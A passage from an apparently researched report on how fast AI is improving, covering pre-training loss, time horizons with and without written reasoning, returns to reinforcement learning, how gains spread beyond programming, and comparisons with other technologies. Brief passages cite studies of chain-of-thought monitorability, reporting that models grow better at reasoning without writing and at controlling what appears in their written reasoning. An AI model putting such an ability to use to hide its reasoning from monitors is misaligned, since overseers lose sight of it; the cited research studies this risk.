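Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worries that the whole curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small. The test text is also code, from OpenAI's own codebase. Raschka says companies still improve pre-training partly by adjusting the share of code in the training data. A larger share could lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase without improving the model's knowledge of history or law. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

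The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a less dramatic explanation for the sudden drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and the model it called Spud, finished around March 2026, combined two years of research. The company then had much more computing power than its last big run had used, so it could scale up again within months. The five or six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 was enough time for another run, since outsiders estimate the largest runs take three to four months.

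If gw is right, the steep line mostly reflects catching up. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, twice the slow rate but less than a third of the fast one. On this view, progress should slow again once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power. Pachocki expects the opposite and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as early as 2027. The data so far fit both views, and on both, base models are still improving.

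Kaplan reports that Anthropic's pre-training loss has also fallen over time, which is some evidence that the improvement isn't limited to OpenAI. The two companies' loss values can't be compared directly because they depend on each company's tokenizer and test text.

### How well models answer without written reasoning

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so a lower loss doesn't by itself show that the model is more capable. One way to check is to test models without letting them write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought (CoT). A reasoning model then has to do much more of the work in the computation that produces each token, so its score depends more on the base model and less on reasoning training.

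In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use and safety. They used prompts and output restrictions to force each model to answer immediately.

Ward and colleagues measured how hard the questions were in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs with pencil, paper and a calculator. They used recorded times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest. The second was the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, used to reach a correct answer in any of eight attempts. They then fitted the same kind of curve as METR to find each model's 50% horizon.

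| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | 167–691 days |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | About 1,500 | 437 days | 341–571 days |

The horizon without written reasoning has therefore roughly doubled every year since 2019. The trend held when Ward and colleagues dropped any single model or used only questions with measured human times, and doubling times for separate domains ranged from 246 to 387 days. Some questions test memory more than reasoning. All recent models had also been through post-training, so this is not a pure test of a base model. Forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately may also make it perform worse than it could.

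At METR's November rate, time horizons double about 3.3 times a year with written reasoning, compared with once a year without it. If the two kinds of progress multiplied, better internal computation would account for about 30% of the growth and better use of written steps for the rest. This estimate is loose because METR's tasks are long software jobs, while most of the tasks used to measure progress without written reasoning are short questions. But Ward and colleagues also attribute most of the gains to written reasoning since GPT-4, which is when the two trends diverge.

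This supports a weaker form of the domain-by-domain account, in which later training produced most of the progress while the backbone improved exponentially but more slowly. The interval of 167 to 691 days is too wide to show whether the backbone paused between 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

A later test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, suggests a jump. Researchers ran it on 37 of the benchmarks, and it scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the questions were too easy to give a reliable horizon. The plain fit gave 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. Removing the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied lowered the estimate to about 9 minutes. Adding ten hypothetical sets of harder questions, assuming Astra would fail them all, gave about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour, but this estimate depends heavily on that assumption.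 Even so, going from 3 minutes to 9 would have taken more than a year and a half at the earlier rate, and Astra came out within months of GPT-5.5.

Better pre-training probably caused some of this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pre-training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for this correlation.

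But Astra may also have a different design. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI built it with a new architecture, and draganover describes it as reportedly a looped transformer. Such a network passes information through the same layers several times before producing each token, so it can do more internal computation per token. If so, the jump is weaker evidence for the value of a lower loss. A new architecture would still count as progress in the backbone, as the residual block did in 2015.

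### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produced large gains quickly after 2024. Lorica notes that it accounts for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. Many observers expect such gains to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, because a company can raise that share from 1% to 50% only once.

In the invented example below, total training compute grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. The company raises the share used for reinforcement learning to half, then keeps it there. The example assumes that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds one unit of capability.

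| Year | Total compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Growth in reinforcement learning | Capability gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | | |
| 1 | 350 | 10% | 35 times | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 50% | 17.5 times | 1.24 |
| 3 | 4,288 | 50% | 3.5 times | 0.54 |

In year 3 the gain falls by more than half, although the technique works as well as before and the company spends more on it than ever. On this view, the faster growth after 2024 is a one-time boost that puts progress ahead of the long-run trend, perhaps by less than a year, and growth then returns to its old pace.

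*METR Time Horizons*, the forum post from early 2026, described a scenario of this kind in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of the year. METR's November estimate was about 3.6 months. That estimate averages over recent models, so it could miss a slowdown in the newest ones, but it shows no sign of a return to seven months.

The ECI gives a similar result. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the index by company. The best scores overall began to rise twice as fast in the second half of 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reasoning training caused both speedups, reaching Anthropic a year later. On this reading, neither company has yet fallen back to its earlier rate. A short burst from a rising share of compute would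 have ended by now, at least at OpenAI, where the faster trend has lasted about two years.

That doesn't refute the argument about shares, because pre-training improved in the same months that reinforcement learning should have slowed, and the improvement may have offset the slowdown. This would fit a puzzle in METR's data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss breaks sharply from its trend in 2026, while the ECI and another capability index do not. If capability depended only on the base model, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should have been obvious in both indices.

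METR's alternative hypothesis is that models differ in how well they turn additional output tokens into better results. If so, a model with a much better base but only slightly better use of long reasoning would improve less on the indexes than its loss implies. The published data can't distinguish this explanation from a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

Companies can also move money between the two kinds of training. Lorica describes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. They can make the opposite switch too. A slowdown in one kind of training may therefore only mean that the other was a better use of money that year.

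### Why Claude Mythos Preview improved so much

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. On the company's internal version of the ECI, the model scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic's models had previously taken about six months to gain that much. Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The gap between these figures shows how much the estimate depends on a single model.

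A larger base model probably explains much of the jump. Leaked information placed Mythos in a new class above Anthropic's Opus models, and Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had trained it with about 10^27 operations, the scale GPT-5 would have needed to continue OpenAI's old pattern. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was only about one point above the trend of earlier Anthropic models. This is indirect evidence for a larger base, which would have helped only Mythos, whereas a better post-training method could have helped both models. The inference isn't safe, since Anthropic may have developed a new method too late to use it for Opus 4.7.

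Later training also contributed. The notes *Claude Mythos Preview*, which summarise the system card, list substantial post-training after pre-training on internet text, other datasets and AI-generated data. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was also still benefiting from the faster growth that came with large-scale reasoning training. The figure of 1.9 fits that view because it is close to the doubling that OpenAI had experienced earlier.

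Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but kept the details secret, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 8 points came from each of the two stages. Most likely, both contributed, and the larger base model put Mythos above the line that Opus 4.7 stayed on. If so, large-scale pre-training was again producing worthwhile gains about a year after GPT-4.5 had made it look like a bad investment.

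### Why the base model and later training are hard to separate

Even with full information, it is difficult to divide the credit between the base model and reinforcement learning, because each changes what the other can achieve. Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more likely, so the model must first succeed occasionally. Suppose developers let a model attempt every task 100 times. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, only about 1% of tasks produce any success to learn from. If a better base model succeeds once in 100 attempts, about 63% of tasks do. Yet both models would fail almost every task on a test that allowed one attempt at each.

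Reasoning models depended on the base model in this way. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that an internal OpenAI project in mid-2023 gave the first convincing signs that reasoning training would scale. He describes the training as unlocking an ability to form chains of thought that pre-trained models already had. GPT-4's base model was then less than a year old. Some of what looks like progress from post-training between 2023 and 2025 may therefore be a delayed effect of earlier pre-training.

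The order of the improvements also affects how much credit each one gets. Suppose capability is the base model's strength multiplied by the effect of later training, and both start at 1. A new base model doubles the first number, and improvements in later training raise the second to 5, so capability goes from 1 to 10. If the new base comes first, it adds 1 and later training adds 8. If later training comes first, it adds 4 and the new base adds 5. The new base therefore gets one-ninth of the credit in the first case and five-ninths in the second. Measuring the gains in logarithms removes this problem, but only if the effect of later training doesn't depend on the base, and the example of rare successes suggests that it does.

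Developers can also use finished models to produce pre-training data. A reasoning model can write solutions, explanations and programs, and developers can add the correct ones to the data for the next base model. Anthropic's use of synthetic data for Mythos shows that such material has entered the training of leading models. Models can gain skills as well as knowledge from this data. Wang and colleagues found that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

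Computer vision had a limited version of this loop. Noisy Student learned partly from labels that an earlier network had generated, but improvements in object detectors did not change ResNet-50, the backbone many of them used. In language models, text that a model generates after a breakthrough in reasoning can be used to pre-train the next base model. A lower pre-training loss may then partly reflect the training that the previous model received after its own pre-training.

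## How far gains spread beyond mathematics and programming

Most of the evidence for fast progress comes from code. OpenAI measured its pre-training loss on its own codebase, METR's time horizons rest mainly on software tasks, and the measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Yet according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That follows only if progress in code comes with progress in other knowledge work.

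### Why checkable work improves first

Reinforcement learning can only be as good as the score it learns from. Tests can check a program within seconds and are usually accurate, so a model can learn from thousands of attempts.

Where no exact test exists, a person or another AI model has to grade the work, and their mistakes slow learning. Suppose a grader judges attempts correctly 70% of the time and errs at random. Good attempts then pass 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, a difference of 0.4, compared with 1 for an exact test. If about half the attempts are good, averaging out the grader's errors takes roughly six times as many attempts (1/0.4²) as an exact test would need. If the grader is right only 55% of the time, it takes about a hundred times as many.

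Extra attempts don't correct a grader's systematic mistakes. For example, if the grader gives higher scores to confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. A company also can't collect thousands of attempts at work whose results take months to arrive.

*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) treats verifiability as a matter of degree. On this view, the usual training methods also work on tasks that are harder to check, but take longer, and some of what models learn from easily checked tasks carries over to them. Todd thinks people who expect AI to stay narrow confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI improving slowly at them.

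Whether AI progress is exponential or a series of gains in separate domains, AI should be ahead in programming. But it should improve about as fast in fields without automatic checks only if progress is exponential.

The size of the gap between two fields' time horizons can mislead. When time horizons double every four months, a field two years behind programming has horizons 64 times shorter. If it improves at the same rate, it reaches programming's present level in two years. If its horizons instead double every 20 months, the ratio between programming's horizons and its own grows about fivefold each year.

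### What one score for all benchmarks can show

The ECI works only to the extent that models that do better on one benchmark also do better on the others. Statisticians call a quantity that accounts for this pattern a general factor, and proponents of the exponential view can cite it as a sign of general capability.

A general factor can also appear when gains in one field don't spread to others. The scores below are invented for an example in which a company trains each new model on mathematics, law and spreadsheets separately, and training on one doesn't help with the other two.

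| Model | Mathematics | Law | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Second year | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Third year | 75% | 70% | 80% |

The model that is best at mathematics is also best at law and spreadsheets, so one number summarises all three columns well. The same model leads in all three because the company worked on everything every year. To show that gains spread, researchers would have to train a model in one field and test it in another, or compare models of the same age whose developers had different priorities.

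### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates separate time horizons and growth rates from nine existing benchmarks. METR chose these benchmarks because they had published results for many leading models and some information on how long the tasks take people.

For several benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both the model's horizon and how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR therefore used the average slope from its own software tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and then found the horizon that would produce the observed score. When METR tested this method on its software tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

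METR had to calculate the horizon differently for self-driving. It took crowdsourced data on how far Tesla's driving system travels before the driver has to take over, and converted distance into time. If takeovers occur at random and 30 minutes apart on average, the chance of driving for *t* minutes without one is *e^(−t/30)*. This chance falls to 50% at 30 × ln 2, or about 21 minutes, which is the 50% horizon.

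| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics and programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Computer use fits the idea of a general trend with a delay. At a doubling time of four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap is about two years of progress, and METR describes computer use as roughly that far behind. Inaccurate clicking may have been part of the problem. In a sample of failures from the OSWorld benchmark, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. But models also did badly on WebArena, which lets them read the structure of a web page as text, so clicking can't be the whole explanation.

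Tesla's slow progress is weak evidence of how far a gain spreads within one model, because its driving system is separate from the language models in the other rows. It does show that growth rates can differ widely between AI systems. METR thinks that Waymo, a competitor, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed for the calculation.

A time horizon makes no sense in some fields. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because questions about longer videos are barely harder. METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

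In every field where METR could estimate a trend, the time horizon grew exponentially or slightly faster. This is evidence against the strictest version of the view that AI advances separately in each domain, but almost all the fields had tasks that a computer could score. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and easy to score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning. Researchers may also tend to write benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that the nine benchmarks don't cover.

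Many of the human times were also rough estimates. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, timed himself on 28 questions. For a programming benchmark, he relied on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. These estimates are good enough to detect a 50-fold gap between fields, but not to distinguish a doubling time of three months from one of four.

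### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's evaluations in 2026 partly filled the gap. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on checkable tasks, and the same update also covered two kinds of judgment that matter for AI research. Newsroom America relays the results.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. However, METR's overall grade for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both judgments may be accurate, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that a researcher would choose to run.

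The grades suggest improvement over the year, but they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Each result requires an expert's time, and verbal grades aren't measured in units that could double.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had tested the same kind of reasoning in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release with a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). The dataset contains more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and researchers compare the scores.

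Todd extrapolates the LMCA results since 2023 and expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028. If so, conceptual reasoning is behind programming but improving steadily. But agreement with experts is a limited test of philosophical ability, because a model could do well by learning which arguments specialists like, without being able to produce a good new one.

The contrast can also appear within a single model. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) qualified its assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.2, in a similar way. It called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks",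 mainly because the model did well in a constrained version of a public contest in AI research and development.

Other evidence suggests that research judgment is improving too. Todd cites *TasteVal*, a benchmark in which a model designs experiments to improve an outcome, such as the result of training another model for a specific task. A model with better judgment designs more efficient experiments, so it reaches the same performance with less computing power. Progress on the benchmark sped up around the start of 2026.

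These findings are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. In *TasteVal*, the researchers define the outcome, and the model has to find a good way to improve it. Mythos 5 went wrong when it had to decide what counted as success. The first ability could keep growing quickly while the second improved more slowly, even though people call both research taste.

### Law and writing

Todd's examples from law and writing point towards broad improvement, though some are stronger evidence than others. On a benchmark of realistic legal work from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. The scores appear to come from different versions of the benchmark, so the true rise may be larger or smaller. A strict pass mark can also hide earlier progress, so GPT-5.4 may still have been useful to lawyers despite its score of zero.

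For creative writing, Todd cites Text Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The leading models have improved steadily, apart from a brief setback with Claude Opus 4.8. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-generated passages to ones by well-known authors more than half the time. Both tests measure immediate preferences for fairly short texts. These preferences are much easier to collect and train on than judgments of whole novels.

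Sales figures cover whole books but don't directly measure the quality of the writing. According to Todd, about 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and these books earned about 10% of revenue. That means they earned, on average, less than half as much per book as other books. Readers do buy them, but low prices and the number of books published could explain the sales even if the writing hasn't improved.

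Showing that AI is improving at a hard-to-verify task requires a measure of performance, which developers can often use for training too. Progress on a legal benchmark may therefore mean that ability spread from programming to law, or that companies started training for law. The difference doesn't matter to a law firm, but it matters a great deal for the dispute between the two accounts, because only the first explanation would let progress reach fields that nobody has worked on.

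### What happens when researchers hand over real tasks

OpenAI has published data on real work that its researchers delegated to coding agents, rather than on test tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). A task counts as a success if the agent finished it without human intervention.

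| Estimated time for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Inference code is programming, and developers can test much of it, so checkability alone doesn't determine which tasks agents get better at first. A task's difficulty, its length and the need to understand a large existing system also matter. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that people are "still central to AI development".

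The success rates allow a rough estimate of time horizons on these tasks. The calculation below treats the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draws METR's success curve through the two results for each month.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

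The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon barely moved, because success in October fell less steeply as tasks got longer, which widened the gap between the two horizons. The 80% estimate is very sensitive to the October success rates. If they had been 47% and 33%, the 80% horizon would have been 29 minutes.

Naam bases his criticism of AI forecasts on 80% horizons. He calculates that extrapolating METR's trend with ECI scores gives a best horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios he stresses, 33 and 41, compare each company's results with an extrapolation for the same models. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, is further off, with ratios of 111 and 114.

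Naam attributes the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. A test that a computer marks as right or wrong favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones, even within computer science. METR has found the same effect in its studies, where agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests.

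### Objections to Naam's comparison

Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong index to extrapolate from. By Epoch AI's approximate rule, a factor of 33 amounts to about 25 ECI points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so an inaccurate ECI score is unlikely to explain the whole factor. The conversion to 80% reliability is less reliable. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, and if that error carried over to the extrapolation, correcting it would reduce the factor from 33 to about 3.

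Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain why the ratio rises from 33 to 133 when Naam compares OpenAI's results with the best model from any company, but it can't explain the 33, which concerns OpenAI's own models. Naam's reply is more about Anthropic's lack of disclosure than about the objection. He complains that the company has not released comparable data and that it made METR redact the strongest evidence from a report on its research.

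The last objection is that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may leave essential information out of a request, or ask for an improvement that turns out not to exist. If a fifth of tasks are like this, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80%. Far fewer of METR's tasks are impossible, since most of the original 170 had each been completed by at least one person. The table shows the October estimate recalculated assuming that a fixed share of tasks in both bands was impossible.

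| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

Impossible tasks could therefore hide a good deal of ability. But if OpenAI's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 makes the extrapolated horizon about six and a half hours. Even if 30% of tasks were impossible, the corrected horizon would be only a fifth of that.

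Part of the remaining gap may come from whose hours are counted. METR times people who are new to a project, and describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. OpenAI's bands presumably refer to researchers who know the company's systems. When Kwa and colleagues compared outsiders with staff on METR's own code, the outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long. If the same holds at OpenAI, a ratio of 33 shrinks to roughly 2 to 7, even if the tasks are equally hard for AI.

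These corrections overlap, so multiplying them would overstate their effect. Still, they make the ratio of 33 poor evidence that benchmark results are an illusion. The ratio is better evidence that people misunderstand what the hours measure, because an employer who sees a six-hour horizon may expect an agent to take over six hours of an experienced employee's work.

Naam's point about growth is more serious, since a constant difference in units would not slow the trend. The main problem here is that researchers change what they delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, describes agents as handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often.

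OpenAI's published completion rates for tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, 23% in March and 46% in October, could understate agents' improvement by a third if researchers handed over a larger share of difficult tasks in October. To use invented numbers, suppose that 80% of the March tasks were routine, and that agents completed 27% of these and 7% of the difficult ones. The overall rate is then 23%. Suppose that in October only half the tasks were routine, and that agents completed 70% of these and 22% of the difficult ones. The overall rate is then 46%, but with the March mixture it would have been 60%.

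Success rates can also overstate improvements in the model, because they rise as researchers learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them. Running old and new models on one fixed sample of delegated tasks would separate these effects. Until then, OpenAI's figures are good evidence that agents became more useful for real research in 2026, but weak evidence of how quickly their ability grew.

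### A shared trend with uneven delays

The evidence fits a mixture of the two accounts better than either alone. Fields that trail programming have mostly kept improving, which is hard to reconcile with a strict domain-by-domain account. In 2025, computer use was about two years behind programming and improving at a similar rate. Performance at evaluation design, which lacks an automatic check, went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year. Some spread was also more likely in language models than in computer vision, because a language model uses the same parameters for all its tasks.

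Ability is still uneven despite the shared trend. Mythos 5 solved software problems that no public model had solved, but it still chose bad measures of success. The uneven results at OpenAI and the rejected code changes also suggest that the important differences in ability are often within a field rather than between fields. In programming, for example, models pass tests very well but less reliably write code that a maintainer would accept.

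The evidence is weakest on how fast AI is improving at skills that are harder to check. Todd's estimate that these lag by a couple of years is plausible for conceptual reasoning, where LMCA provides a trend over several years. For choosing goals or judging which results matter, the tests are too new and too coarse to show whether the delay is shrinking or growing. METR points out that when AI can automate its own research will probably depend on the last skills it acquires, so a long delay in one of these could matter more than rapid progress in all the others.

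## Whether the pace is unusual

Both accounts start from the observation that AI is improving fast. Whether that pace is unusual depends on what it is compared with, such as other technologies, the resources companies put into AI, or forecasters' expectations.

### Rates of improvement in other technologies

Exponential improvement is normal for a technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, review decades of measurements and conclude that the best performance achieved so far usually follows this curve:

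*Q(t) = Q₀·e^(kt)*

If performance *Q* grows exponentially over time *t*, measured in years, at a yearly rate *k*, it doubles every 0.69/*k* years. This analysis relies in particular on work by Farmer and Lafond, who found in 2016 that long-run progress is a random walk around an exponential trend. Each year's improvement varies by chance, but the average rate stays about the same. Such a trend can resemble an S-curve over short periods, but not over longer ones.

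An exponential trend in AI would therefore be unremarkable unless its rate stood out. Singh and colleagues estimated the improvement rate, *k*, for 1,757 technologies covering 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015. Only 30 had performance records long enough to measure *k* directly. Among those 30, technologies whose patents were more central in the citation network improved faster, and the researchers used this relationship to estimate *k* for the rest.

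| Technology | Yearly rate *k* | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 1.9% | 36 years |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 5 years |
| Average of all 1,757 technologies | 19.2% | 3.6 years |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 36.5% | 1.9 years |
| Routing in computer networks | 113.9% | 7.3 months |
| Management of client-server networks | 228.8% | 3.6 months |

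Only 201 of the technologies improved faster than chips, and more than half of those were in computing and communications. In this table, METR's original seven-month doubling time would put AI level with network routing, and the estimate from November 2026 would put it level with the fastest technology.

The highest rates are hard to believe, however. At 228.8%, performance would grow almost tenfold a year, or by a factor of about 10^39 over the 39 years of patents. It is safer to compare AI with technologies whose progress people have measured directly.

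DNA sequencing is one of the fastest of these. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, reading a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and around $500 in 2022, so the cost halved every 14 months on average. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, which collects the data, plots them against Moore's law. If the cost had halved every two years, as it would at the pace of Moore's law, a genome would still have cost about $70,000 in 2022. Much of the difference came from a new generation of sequencing machines in 2008, which cut the cost in one year by about as much as Moore's law would have in a decade. Sudden changes of pace after a new method, like the one that followed reasoning training in AI, have happened in other fields too.

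### Why time horizons don't fit in the ranking

A doubled time horizon has no fixed meaning, because a task that is only somewhat harder may take a person several times as long. A halved price for sequencing a genome is easier to interpret, since the genome being read is the same.

The choice of measure also matters more in AI than in most technologies, for which Singh and colleagues report about the same rate whichever measure of performance researchers use. In AI, time horizons double within months, while the ECI rises by a fixed number of points a year. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses an index built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. The index rises when scores improve and when researchers introduce new benchmarks. It doubled every two and a half to three years, so by that measure AI improved more slowly than chips.

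The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance allows a fairer comparison. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that computing power has historically become about 30% cheaper each year. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of four each year, or by half every six months.

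That is more than twice as fast as DNA sequencing and almost four times as fast as chips. The figure is rough, partly because the price of computing power rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. It also measures how quickly existing performance gets cheaper, which may differ from how quickly the best models improve. Still, it suggests that AI is among the fastest-improving technologies anyone has measured, though by a much smaller margin than the time-horizon chart implies.

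### What the growth of inputs explains

Some critics think even this makes AI progress look more impressive than it is, because companies keep putting more resources into it. Douglas and Verstyuk cite estimates that the computing power used to train milestone models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If resources grow exponentially while capability rises by equal steps, each step takes more resources than the last. This is a common pattern that economists call diminishing returns.

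Douglas and Verstyuk put the argument into a standard economic formula:

*Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)*

*Y* is progress in AI, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is a productivity factor. The exponent *α* determines how strongly progress depends on computing power. In a competitive market, *α* should equal the share of an industry's income that goes to equipment and other capital instead of staff. For research organisations in the United States, that share is about 0.20.

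If *α* is 0.20 and the number of researchers stays the same, output doubles once for every five doublings of computing power. The total stock of computing power has doubled about every two years, so output should double about every ten. AI papers and patents have doubled at about that rate. If computing power for AI doubled every six months, output would double every two and a half years, close to the rate of the benchmark index. The formula, with an exponent taken from payroll data, thus accounts for both rates, although Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that a few decades of yearly figures are a small sample.

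Other technologies also need growing inputs to keep improving. In many industries, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. When production grows exponentially, costs fall exponentially too, which makes Wright's law indistinguishable from Moore's law. AI is unusual in how fast its inputs have grown.

Defenders of the exponential account reply that AI's effect on the world in a given year depends on what it can do, regardless of the resources needed to build it. A programmer's job is no safer because the model that threatens it needed four times as much computing power as the previous one. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from diminishing returns that progress must be slow, but it doesn't show that the pace can last, which depends heavily on those resources.

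The table below uses the growth rates above, with the assumption that capability rises by one unit each time computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold.

| Scenario | Computing power per year | Efficiency per year | Capability gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.1 |
| Spending stays level | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 0.6 |
| Spending stays level and efficiency grows half as fast | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 0.4 |

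The last row is the more likely result of a freeze in spending, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. Progress would then slow by almost two-thirds but not stop. Spending can't keep growing at its current rate for long. With computing power getting 30% cheaper each year, a company has to spend 2.8 times as much as the year before to get four times as much computing power. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would be followed four years later by one costing about $60 billion.

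### What forecasters expected

A pace can also be unusual in that informed people didn't expect it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. The forecasters included Todd, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are difficult benchmarks in mathematics and programming.

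| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
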